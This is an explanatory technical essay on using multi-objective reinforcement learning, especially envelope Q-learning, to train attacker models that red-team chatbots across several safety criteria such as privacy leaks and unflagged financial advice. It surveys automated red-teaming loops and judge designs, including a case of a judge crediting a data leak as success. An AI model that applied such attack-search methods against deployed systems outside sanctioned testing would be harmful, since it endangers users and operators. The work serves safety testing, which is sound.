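# Envelope Q-learning versus weighted-sum reward in automated red-teaming of language models

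## Testing a language model on several safety criteria at once

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system fail, in order to measure or fix the weakness. People first red-teamed language models, the programs behind chatbots, by typing questions themselves and noting which replies were offensive or dangerous. In automated red-teaming, a second program writes the questions. It often learns to do this through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

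The operator of a chatbot usually has several safety requirements, and a reply can break one while meeting the others. The designer of a red-teaming search can add up the scores for these requirements with fixed weights and train on the total, or keep the scores separate as a vector, as multi-objective reinforcement learning does. Envelope Q-learning (EQL), an algorithm from 2019, keeps them separate and trains one network to act well under every possible set of weights. Mathematics can only partly settle whether EQL finds failures that a weighted sum misses. The rest requires experiments, and those with EQL so far have used games, simulators and control problems.

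### The red-teaming loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop. One language model, the attacker, writes a test input, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. In the main experiment, the judge was a classifier that estimated how likely the reply was to be offensive, but a judge can also be a few lines of code that look for a social security number. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning then gives the attacker a reward that rises with the judge's score, which trains it to write more of the kinds of input that led to higher rewards.

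*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, built to test the filters around financial chatbots. In each round, the attacker generates twelve attempts at each of four attack goals. The judge gives every reply a compliance score *c* between 0 and 1, the attacker earns 1 − *c*, and a reply with *c* below 0.25 counts as a break. Training reinforces an attempt if it earned more than the average of the twelve attempts at the same goal. The reported runs last fifty rounds.

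Large laboratories now spend heavily on automated red-teaming. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant), and uses it in training its production models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red repeatedly sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts, dropping attacks that fail and pursuing those that work.

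### One reply, two violations

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an industry benchmark, sorts hazardous replies into twelve categories. Under "privacy", a reply fails if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a bank-account number. Under "specialized advice", it fails if it gives financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer. A bank's chatbot might answer a question about savings by quoting another customer's account number and recommending, without a disclaimer, that the user put everything into one fund. That reply would violate both criteria, a joint failure that is arguably worse for the bank than either violation alone.

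Ghosh and colleagues recognise that a reply can fall under several categories, but they ask their human annotators only whether it is unacceptable under any of them. This is sensible for a benchmark, since annotators don't have to make fine distinctions between categories. It would be a poor reward for an attacker, however, because the attacker would earn the maximum by breaking whichever criterion is easiest and would gain nothing by breaking another as well.

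A judge can easily give more detail than a single score. The one in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) must list every category that an unsafe reply violates, from options that include privacy and specialized advice. This list is already a vector of ones and zeros, but each entry still has to be correct. Liu and colleagues insist that each violation needs evidence for its own criterion, because a judge that detects one kind of misbehaviour may give credit for another. In their example, the goal of the test is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe. The reply discloses a woman's email address and phone number but contains no recipe, and the judge still records a success. Splitting one score into several does not prevent this error, and it creates more places where the error can occur.

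### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent faces a situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now.

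The Q-value of an action is the total that the agent can expect if it takes this action in the current state and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r*₀ the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next reward, and E the expected value. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

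*Active Attacks* (2025) applies these terms to red-teaming. The agent is the attacker, the action is a complete prompt, and the reward comes from a classifier that scores the target's reply. A test then ends after one step, so the discount factor has no effect. It matters when the attacker holds a conversation, because the state is then the exchange so far, and a harmless opening question may lead to a reward three turns later. Perez et al. and Liu et al. both adjusted the attacker's policy directly instead of using Q-learning. That is the usual practice with language models, and it is one reason to be cautious about applying EQL results to red-teaming.

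### Weights, fronts and a strategy that no weights select

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the standard account of what changes when there are several objectives. The reward becomes a vector, with one entry per criterion, and so does the expected total **V** that a policy earns. To rank policies one needs a further ingredient. The simplest is a weight vector **w**, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, which turns **V** into a single figure:

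**w** · **V** = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ

Sums of this kind are used routinely. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) scores attempts to elicit unsafe text by adding half of each of two judges' scores, one for the attack's specific goal and one for a general content policy.

Suppose an attacker could learn five strategies against the bank's chatbot. The invented figures below give the share of tests in which the chatbot breaks each criterion.

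| Strategy | Privacy | Advice | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With equal weights B comes out on top. The other four, which do quite different things to the chatbot, all receive the same 0.50.

One strategy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. B dominates E, so a tester can ignore E whatever their priorities. No strategy dominates A, B, C or D, so these four make up the Pareto front. Moving from any of them to another raises the score on one criterion and lowers it on the other.

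If *w* is the weight on privacy and 1 − *w* the weight on advice, D has the highest weighted sum when *w* is below one third, B when *w* is between one third and about 0.71, and A when *w* is above that. C never has the highest sum. It comes closest when *w* is one third, where it reaches 0.57 and B and D both reach 0.63. The convex coverage set is the part of the Pareto front that has the highest weighted sum for at least one weight vector, which here is A, B and D. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019), which introduced EQL, defines it for a set of returns as every point **r** on the front for which some weight vector **w** satisfies **w** · **r** ≥ **w** · **r′** for every other point **r′** on the front.

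C lies in a dent in the front, and such points can matter in practice. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company with three sites. Two yield one mineral each. The third yields both, but so little that no combination of prices makes it the most profitable. The owner may still prefer the third site, for instance to keep two groups of clients partly satisfied, and no weighted sum can express that preference.

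### What counts as a better search

A bank that worries most about leaks may want to find the worst possible privacy failure and care little about how the model does on advice. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the privacy score alone (strategy A in the table) already aims at this, and there is no obvious reason why a method built for all weights at once should do better at it.

More often, testers want to find many different failures, and an attacker trained towards a single goal does this badly. The most aggressive attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Beutel and colleagues therefore ask for attacks that are both effective and diverse, and *Active Attacks* goes further, arguing that red-teaming is not purely a reward-maximisation problem. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and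 colleagues measure risk coverage, semantic diversity and fidelity as separate objectives and report trade-offs between them.

A method that covers many weight vectors produces a variety of trade-offs between criteria, but not necessarily variety in wording or tactics. Strategies A and D differ in what they make the chatbot do wrong, yet each could consist of one trick repeated a thousand times. Two entirely different tricks with the same scores would also look identical in the table. Variety in wording or tactics therefore needs a separate measure, and in most designs it also needs a separate reward.

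*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the only direct comparison of EQL with a weighted sum as a tool for finding failures. It defines its target as a test in which the vehicle violates several requirements simultaneously. Average scores don't show whether this happens. Strategy E might cause data leaks in half of its tests and bad advice in the other half, or it might cause both in the same half, and its scores in the table would be the same. For B, the share of joint failures could be anything from 30% to 60%. Because a weighted sum adds the scores, with fixed weights it gives the same total reward for two separate violations as for one test that contains both. A designer who wants joint failures can reward them explicitly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies its judge's subscores, so a near-zero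 on an essential one brings the whole reward close to zero. Its subscores rate the quality of an attack, such as faithfulness to the goal, but the same arithmetic would work for safety criteria.

Whether EQL "finds more" therefore depends on which of these a tester means, and a method can easily do better on variety but worse on severity.

### One set of weights or many

EQL's advantage depends just as much on the method it is compared with. Fixed-weight search is ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, with one weight vector throughout. In the invented example, a search with equal weights finds only strategy B. A weight sweep repeats the search with many weight vectors, and a reasonably fine one would find A, B and D. EQL aims to find the same three with one network instead of many runs. It could therefore find more strategies than a search with a single fixed weight vector.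 Since a sweep can find the same strategies as EQL, any advantage over a sweep would most plausibly come from needing fewer tests, because experience gathered under one set of weights can help with another. Even a perfect sweep would miss strategy C, and so would a perfect EQL as long as it ranks actions by weighted sums.

Claims that EQL is superior often rest on comparisons with a single fixed set of weights, which is a weaker rival than a sweep over many. Wu and colleagues compared EQL with one equally weighted reward in a driving simulator, without a sweep, and found each method ahead on a different measure. The original tests by Yang and colleagues used stronger main competitors, which covered many weights through either a single network that takes the weights as an input or an outer loop that selects new weights to try. But those tests used games, a dialogue task and similar benchmarks,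 and none searched for safety failures.

No one appears to have used envelope Q-learning (EQL) to test a language model on several safety criteria at once. Four arXiv queries and one web search on 6 December 2026 found no published run of EQL against a language model. The closest result, *RedTopic* (2025), cites the EQL paper but trains its attacker with its own multi-objective loop. Recent papers do use EQL in other fields. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies it to bus priority at traffic lights, and *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) applies it to a simulated agent that must balance energy, safety and achievement.

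Part of the explanation may be technical. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues) lists EQL as a method for discrete actions (a fixed set of choices), and EQL's network outputs a separate value for every action on every criterion. This suits tasks such as playing a game or controlling a traffic light. An attacker that writes free text must choose repeatedly from tens of thousands of word fragments before it earns any reward, and there is no published evidence yet that EQL can handle this.

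## How envelope Q-learning works and what it guarantees

Other methods also train one network to act under every weight vector, but EQL differs in that it can use its estimate for one weight vector to correct its estimate for another. If EQL finds failures that those methods miss, this is the most likely reason.

### The network and its training loop

The network takes two inputs, the current state *s* and a weight vector **w**. For each action *a*, it outputs a vector **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**), which contains the total the agent can expect on each criterion if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can under the weights **w**. Yang and colleagues tested EQL in a game where the agent turns left or right at each fork of a tree until it reaches a fruit with six nutrients, which serve as the criteria. With two actions and six criteria, the network has twelve outputs. It is small, with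 four hidden layers of 128 to 512 units.

To choose an action, the agent computes the weighted sum of each action's totals and takes the action with the highest sum. This is why EQL needs a fixed list of actions.

Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode (one game, or one conversation with a target model), the algorithm draws a weight vector at random.
2. The agent plays the episode under those weights. It usually takes the action with the highest weighted sum and sometimes a random one.
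3. After every move, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state, but not the weights.
4. For each update, it samples some stored moves and a fresh set of random weight vectors, and pairs every move with every weight vector.
5. It computes a target for each pair and adjusts the network's parameters so that the outputs move towards the targets.

In Yang and colleagues' dialogue experiment, each update paired 64 stored moves with 32 weight vectors, giving 2,048 pairs. A stored move can be reused with different weights because the weights affect which action the agent picks but not how the environment responds. Suppose an attacker asks a bank's chatbot about another customer's savings while privacy carries most of the weight. The judge still scores the reply on financial advice, so the record can later help the attacker when advice carries more weight. Every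 new test requires a call to the target model and another to the judge, so this reuse could save a good deal of money.

Replay is not unique to EQL, however, since Yang and colleagues also gave it to their main competitor. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) warn in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that experience gathered under one weight vector can harm training for another, because the moves the second needs may be missing or vastly outnumbered. EQL should reduce this problem by drawing weights at random, so that the stored moves come from many different weights.

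### The envelope update

The target in step 5 combines the reward just received with an estimate of what will follow. Abels and colleagues, whose network also takes weights as an input and returns vectors, use what I call here the scalarised update:

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(*s′*, *a\**, **w**), where *a\** maximises **w** · **Q**(*s′*, *a*, **w**)

The envelope update searches more widely:

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(*s′*, *a\**, **w\***), where *a\** and **w\*** together maximise **w** · **Q**(*s′*, *a*, **w′**) over all actions *a* and all weight vectors **w′**

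Both formulas score the network's estimates with the current weights, **w**, and **w′** only determines which estimates are compared. The search therefore covers what the agent could achieve by acting as it would under other weights.

For example, suppose an attacker is midway through a conversation with the bank's chatbot. Its last message caused a privacy violation but no bad advice, so the reward is (1, 0). The discount factor is 0.9, and the algorithm is updating the estimate for equal weights, (0.5, 0.5). For the next state, the network's best estimate under equal weights is (3, 3), while under the weights (0.2, 0.8) it gives (2, 8) for one of the actions.

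| Update | Next-state estimate | Its weighted sum | Target | Weighted sum of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised | (3, 3) | 3.0 | (3.7, 2.7) | 3.2 |
| Envelope | (2, 8) | 5.0 | (2.8, 7.2) | 5.0 |

If (2, 8) is accurate, the attacker already has a strategy that scores better even under equal weights. It learned this strategy when advice had more weight, and the estimate for equal weights does not yet reflect it. The envelope update corrects that estimate immediately, whereas the scalarised update corrects it only after training under equal weights leads to the same strategy, which Yang and colleagues expect to take many more iterations.

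If (2, 8) is too high, the envelope update spreads the error. Any method that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and with two actions and 32 weight vectors, EQL picks from 64 estimates while the scalarised update picks from two. Yang and colleagues reduce this bias with double Q-learning, a standard technique that uses two copies of the network. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) explains that the current network selects the action and weights, and an older copy supplies the vector for the target. An estimate that is too high in one copy may not be too high in the other. Some inaccuracy seems to remain. On the simplest of the 2019 benchmarks, EQL's predictions of its own results were less accurate than the scalarised competitor's, although it behaved just as well.

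In many red-teaming designs, the choice between the two updates makes no difference. When the attacker sends one complete prompt and the test ends with the reply, as in *Active Attacks*, there is no next state, so the target is the reward vector under both updates. EQL would still try different prompts under different weights, but so would a scalarised method with the same network. The envelope can help only when an attack takes several steps, either because it is a conversation or because the designer treats each token of a prompt as a separate action.

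### Two losses and a gradual shift

A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. EQL uses two. The vector loss compares the target with the network's output criterion by criterion, and the utility loss compares only their weighted sums:

*L*ᴬ = E[‖**y** − **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**)‖²]

*L*ᴮ = E[|**w** · **y** − **w** · **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**)|]

Suppose the target is (2.8, 7.2), as above, and the network returns (5, 5). Under equal weights, both vectors have a utility of 5.0, so the utility loss is zero. The vector loss is 2.2² + 2.2² = 9.68.

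According to Yang and colleagues, each loss is hard to minimise alone. The best trade-offs are separate points, so the vector loss has many local minima where training can get stuck. The utility loss has fewer local minima, but many different vectors minimise it. They therefore train on a mixture, (1 − λ)*L*ᴬ + λ*L*ᴮ, and slowly raise λ from 0 to 1. The vector loss first brings the outputs close to totals that the agent can obtain, and the utility loss then moves them towards higher weighted sums.

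Late in training, this schedule leaves the individual entries of a vector almost unconstrained, which can cause errors in the envelope update. Under the weights (0.2, 0.8), the vectors (2, 8) and (10, 6) are both worth 6.8, so the utility loss is the same for both. Under equal weights, however, they are worth 5 and 8. An envelope update that uses the second vector when the first is correct will set its target far too high. The early phase of training makes such errors less likely but cannot exclude them. A tester should count violations in actual conversations rather than rely on the network's forecasts for each criterion.

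### Three theorems

The theory considers an idealised version of the algorithm, which applies the envelope update to every state, action and weight vector in each round. Write T**Q** for the estimates that one such round produces from **Q**. To measure how far apart two sets of estimates are, Yang and colleagues take the largest difference in weighted sums:

*d*(**Q**, **Q′**) = sup |**w** · (**Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**) − **Q′**(*s*, *a*, **w**))|, over all *s*, *a* and **w**

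Let **Q\*** be the ideal estimates, which give for each weight vector the totals of a policy that is optimal under it. Theorem 1 is that **Q\*** is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged:

T**Q\*** = **Q\***

If the estimate for **w** already describes the best policy under **w**, no policy for other weights can score higher under **w**, so the wider search does not improve the estimate.

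Theorem 2 is that T is a contraction, so each round brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least the discount factor:

*d*(T**Q**, T**Q′**) ≤ γ*d*(**Q**, **Q′**), with 0 ≤ γ < 1

Theorem 3 draws the conclusion that repeated rounds converge on the ideal from any starting point:

*d*(Tⁿ**Q**, **Q\***) → 0 as *n* → ∞

With γ = 0.9, an initial error shrinks to less than a tenth of its size within 22 rounds. The theorem guarantees convergence only for the weighted sums, not for the vectors. In the table of invented strategies, A and B tie when the weight on privacy is five sevenths, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two vectors the network returns. This is why *d* is only a pseudo-metric, a distance that can be zero between things that differ.

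The published proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. The distance *d* is computed using only each estimate's own weights, but the envelope update also evaluates the estimate under other weights. Let **Q** be (0, 0) everywhere, and let **Q′** differ only at equal weights, where it is (4, −4). Both have value zero at equal weights, so *d* is zero. But when the algorithm updates the estimate for weights (1, 0), it can pick (4, −4), which has value 4 under those weights. After one round with γ = 0.9, the distance between the two sets is 3.6, but a contraction would have kept it at zero.

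The problem is easy to fix. After one complete round of updates, the estimate for each weight vector scores at least as high under those weights as the estimate for any other vector. From then on the inequality holds, and Theorem 3 follows as before. But this also means that after the first round, searching over other weights never finds anything better, so the envelope and scalarised updates give the same weighted sums. EQL therefore gains nothing under the conditions that the theorems assume. Its advantage depends on some estimates lagging behind others, as (3, 3) lagged behind (2, 8) in the worked example, which happens when the algorithm updates only a few estimates at a time.

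The theorems therefore establish that EQL has the correct target, but not that it reaches that target faster than competing methods. They also give no reason to think that EQL can find a failure that a perfect weight sweep would miss.

The guarantees also assume that preferences are linear, which rules out strategies in a dent in the Pareto front, such as C in the invented example. They further assume that the reward function and the environment's behaviour stay fixed, but a chatbot's operator may repair it halfway through a test.

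### What changes with a neural network

No real program can update every state under every weight vector. Yang and colleagues give a further theorem showing that updates in small batches still converge under extra conditions, including that the algorithm keeps returning to every state and action. For EQL, they also assume that the algorithm updates every weight vector infinitely often. There are infinitely many weight vectors, so in practice the network has to generalise from the ones it was trained on to the rest.

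The error is also bounded when updates are imperfect. If the network always stays within ε of the exact result, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9 and 100ε when γ = 0.99. The bound is only useful if the ε limit holds for all states and actions, including conversations the attacker has never had, and there is no practical way to check this for a language model.

The search over weights becomes approximate too, because the algorithm considers only the weight vectors sampled for the current update. Thirty-two samples cover the range well for two criteria, which allow only 11 different weight vectors in steps of 0.1, but the twelve hazard categories of the AILuminate benchmark allow 352,716. A weight sweep is even less practical with that many criteria, because it needs a separate run for each weight vector.

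With only one sampled weight vector, there are no others to search, so the envelope target is the same as the scalarised one. Yet EQL still scored far higher than its scalarised competitor in the tree game with 64 fruits (0.92 against 0.63 on a measure of how many of the best solutions a method finds). The envelope can hardly explain that gap. It more likely arose because EQL's network returned a full vector for each action, while the competitor's returned a single number. Some of EQL's reported advantage may therefore come from keeping the scores separate, which a scalarised method can also do.

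Settings that the theorems don't cover can determine whether EQL works at all. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a tuned version of EQL with one that used the default settings of a widely used software library. The default version seemed to find no new policies during training, while the tuned version improved steadily and came close to a newer, very sample-efficient method. A red-teaming comparison that tuned only one of its methods would provide little evidence about the other.

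For the video game Super Mario Bros., Yang and colleagues replaced Q-learning with an actor-critic method, which is closer to how people train language models. The actor network gives the probability of each action, and the critic network estimates the vector of future totals. The envelope search runs over the critic's estimates for different weights, and the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. An attacker that writes text could in principle use this design without computing a separate value for every word fragment. But Mario had only seven possible actions, far fewer than the number of word fragments a language model chooses from. The actor must also learn to carry out any strategy that the search finds under other weights.

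### What "adapting the weights" means

In EQL, the designer chooses a probability distribution over weights before training, and the algorithm draws from it throughout, whatever the search has found. Yang and colleagues used bell-shaped distributions, kept the positive part and rescaled each draw to sum to one. Training changes how the network behaves under each weight vector, but EQL does not learn which criteria deserve more weight. If a bank's attacker keeps finding privacy failures and no bad advice, for example, EQL will not shift its draws towards advice.

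EQL does not learn how to weight the objectives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the driving study, describes a procedure in which the agent samples a weight vector before it acts and the updates use further randomly sampled weights. But the paper also says that EQL works by "dynamically adjusting the agent's preferences" during training, and that the reward vector guides the agent in "updating the weights for multiple objectives", which does not match that procedure. The rewards do change the network's parameters, which are also called weights, and λ does shift steadily between the two losses, but neither is a weight on a safety requirement. So if EQL found more joint failures than the equally weighted baseline in that study, the reason cannot be that it learned the right balance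 between avoiding collisions and finishing the route.

Other algorithms do choose weights in response to their results. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) distinguishes these adaptive weights from uniform and random ones. In one adaptive rule, the algorithm compares a policy with its nearest undominated neighbour. It multiplies the weight by about 1.05 on each criterion where the policy does at least as well as the neighbour, and divides it by the same factor on the others. This pushes the two policies apart and spreads the search along the front.

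*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) presents a more targeted method. The algorithm considers only corner weights, which are the extremes and the points where the best known policy changes, because the largest possible shortfall always lies at one of these. It picks the corner weight where a combination of known policies guarantees the greatest improvement.

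On the invented bank strategies, assuming each training run succeeds, this method would first put all the weight on privacy and find A, then put all the weight on advice and find D. A and D tie at equal weights, so it would train there next and find B. No strategy does better at the new ties, which are at weights of one third and five sevenths, so the search would stop after at most five training runs with the whole convex coverage set. EQL has no comparable way to direct training to the remaining gaps in the set.

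Abels and colleagues consider weights that change for an outside reason. In their example, fuel prices rise, and a faster journey may no longer be worth the extra fuel. The agent has to adapt quickly to the user's new priorities without forgetting how to serve the old ones. The red-teaming equivalent would be a bank that starts to worry more about privacy after a leak.

The "policy adaptation" in the title of the 2019 paper is a separate step that happens after training. If the user states the weights, the agent feeds them into the network. If the user has weights in mind but provides only a single overall score, the agent tries to infer them. It assumes that the hidden weights come from a bell-shaped distribution, tries out different weights, and moves the centre of the distribution towards those that earn higher scores. In the tree game, with protein as the only nutrient that counted, Yang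 and colleagues recovered a weight of 0.96 on protein in 15 episodes. Inference was harder in Super Mario, where the largest inferred weight after 100 episodes was on the correct criterion in only three of five versions of the game.

A bank could use this procedure if its reviewers gave each conversation one severity rating but could not say how they weighed privacy against advice. The procedure doesn't change the network's parameters, so it can only select among strategies the attacker has already learned.

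## Which failures a weighted sum can and cannot reach

EQL learns to act well under every weight vector, so the policies it can find are those that are optimal under some weighted sum. Weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine several objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision-making under uncertainty. Their strengths and limits follow from a few lines of algebra and apply equally to EQL and to ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum.

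### Positive weights give an undominated policy

Suppose every criterion has a positive weight and a policy with average scores **V** has the highest weighted sum. If some other policy with scores **V′** dominated it, **V′** would be at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Multiplying each score by its positive weight and adding up would give

**w** · **V′** > **w** · **V**

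This contradicts the assumption that **V** had the highest sum. No policy dominates the winner, so the winner is on the Pareto front.

The argument fails if a weight is zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two actions score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). With all the weight on the first criterion they tie, although the first action dominates the second. A bank that trains an attacker on privacy alone could therefore miss bad advice that the attacker could have provoked while still causing just as many leaks. Even a very small weight on advice would break the tie.

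### No weights select a point in a dent

Suppose three new hypothetical policies attack the bank's chatbot. Policy A causes a privacy violation in 90% of tests and bad advice in 10%, so its average scores are (0.9, 0.1). Policy B scores (0.1, 0.9) and policy C scores (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front if no other policies are available.

Let *w* be the weight on privacy. The weighted sums are 0.1 + 0.8*w* for A, 0.9 − 0.8*w* for B and 0.45 for C. The sums for A and B always add up to 1, so the larger of the two is at least 0.5. C therefore scores at least 0.05 below the better of A and B under every weight vector.

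The same thing happens in any dent. A point **c** lies in a dent if some average of two other points, *p***a** + (1 − *p*)**b**, is higher on every criterion. Then for any weight vector

**w** · **c** < *p*(**w** · **a**) + (1 − *p*)(**w** · **b**) ≤ max(**w** · **a**, **w** · **b**)

The first step holds because the weights are non-negative and at least one is positive. The second holds because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. With more criteria, the average may involve more than two points, but the argument is the same. Conversely, if no average of the available points is higher than **c** on every criterion, then by the supporting hyperplane theorem **c** has the highest sum, perhaps tied, under some weight vector.

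This concerns which policy wins, but a red-teamer may also care about what the search finds during training. A fixed-weight search moving toward A could try some of C's prompts, and the tester can keep the transcripts. But training will move the attacker away from those prompts because others earn more reward.

### EQL and a full sweep have the same target

A perfect weight sweep and a perfect EQL would both find the convex coverage set but miss any points in recesses of the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude such points from EQL's goal.

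In theory, then, EQL takes less compute than a sweep but reaches no additional failures. The distinction between the two methods is also a little blurred. Roijers and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many weight vectors, so it is not obvious that repeated single-objective runs will cover them all. They add that a procedure that guaranteed coverage in a finite number of runs would essentially be a multi-objective method that uses single-objective ones as subroutines. Alegre and colleagues' corner-weight search fits that description well. For A, B and C, two runs are enough, one favouring privacy and one favouring advice.

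### When the policy in the dent is the valuable one

C looks unnecessary because a tester who uses A in half the tests and B in the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both criteria.

But suppose C's violations always occur together. In 45% of tests the chatbot leaks a customer's data and gives bad advice in the same reply, and in the other 55% it does neither.

| Policy | Privacy | Advice | Both in one reply |
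|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | at most 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | at most 0.10 |
| A and B alternating | 0.50 | 0.50 | at most 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only a tenth of A's replies contain bad advice, so at most a tenth can contain both violations. The same limit applies to B and to any mixture of the two. In 1,000 tests, C produces 450 joint failures, while A, B and their mixtures produce at most 100. As with the earlier strategies, the average scores on the two criteria don't show this difference.

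The designer can fix this by adding a third entry to the reward vector, which is 1 if the reply violates both criteria and 0 otherwise. C now scores (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), and A scores at best (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). If the joint entry has weight *u* and the other two share the rest equally, the weighted score is at most 0.5 − 0.4*u* for A and B, and 0.45 for C whatever *u* is. C therefore has the highest score when *u* exceeds one eighth. Ordinary fixed-weight search can then find it, and so can EQL if it receives the same three entries. Keeping the privacy and advice scores separate does not help if nobody scores the joint event.

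This gets unwieldy with many criteria. Ten criteria have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a separate entry for each combination would make the space of weight vectors enormous. A single entry for "at least two violations" keeps that space smaller but treats all combinations alike. It also seems wise to keep some weight on the individual criteria, because joint failures may be very rare at the start of training, and an attacker that gets no reward until it causes one has little to learn from.

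### The score of an average and the average of scores

The trouble with C is an instance of a general distinction. Let **R** be the reward vector that one test earns, and let *u* be any formula that turns a vector into a single score. There are two ways to rate a policy:

*u*(E[**R**]) or E[*u*(**R**)]

The left-hand version, called the scalarised expected return, averages the vectors over many tests and then scores the average. The right-hand version, called the expected scalarised return, scores every test and then averages the scores. The two are identical for a weighted sum, because **w** · E[**R**] = E[**w** · **R**], but not for most other formulas.

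The product of the two scores for a single reply is 1 if both violations occur and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each policy's average scores ranks the alternating policy higher, at 0.25 compared with about 0.20 for C. If the product is instead computed for each reply and then averaged, C ranks higher, at 0.45 compared with at most 0.10 for the alternating policy.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) works through a very similar case. An agent chooses among three actions with returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and the formula is the logarithm of the product of the two returns. A weighted sum picks one of the extremes, (9, 1) or (1, 9). If the agent applies the formula to its average returns, its best policy is to toss a coin between the extremes, which averages (5, 5) and scores log 25. If it applies the formula to each episode, the middle action is best because it scores log 16, while either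 extreme scores log 9.

The appropriate version depends on what the user cares about. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a logistics company, which makes many deliveries and cares about average time and fuel, with a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment. A bank that wants to know how often its chatbot leaks data is in the company's position, while one looking for a single reply that could lead to a lawsuit is closer to the patient's. Felten and colleagues observe that most published algorithms optimise averages or weighted sums, and that per-episode scoring remains understudied.

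Training EQL as usual and then applying a different formula to its outputs would not work, because its network estimates average vectors, which no longer contain the necessary information. Vamplew and colleagues show this with a simpler form of Q-learning. In their example, one action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and the other always returns (8, −3, −3). The score is twice the first entry minus the product of the other two, so the first action always scores 9 and the second always scores 7. But the first action's average vector is (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5, so an agent that stores averages prefers the wrong action. They ran 100 trials at each of many settings. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong choice, and the higher rates that did work are unlikely to suit more complex tasks.

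In a conversation, the attacker's best next move can also depend on what it has already achieved. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the score is the lower of two totals, and the agent can choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5). Similarly, an attacker that has already obtained a leak should concentrate on eliciting bad advice. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that this dependence on past rewards breaks the Bellman equation, the step-by-step relation between present and future rewards that Q-learning relies on.

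There is a neat way around this. Kim and colleagues add the rewards earned so far to the state, and at each step they pay the agent the increase in its score:

*r̃* = *u*(**R**ₛₒ ₊ₐᵣ + **r**) − *u*(**R**ₛₒ ₊ₐᵣ)

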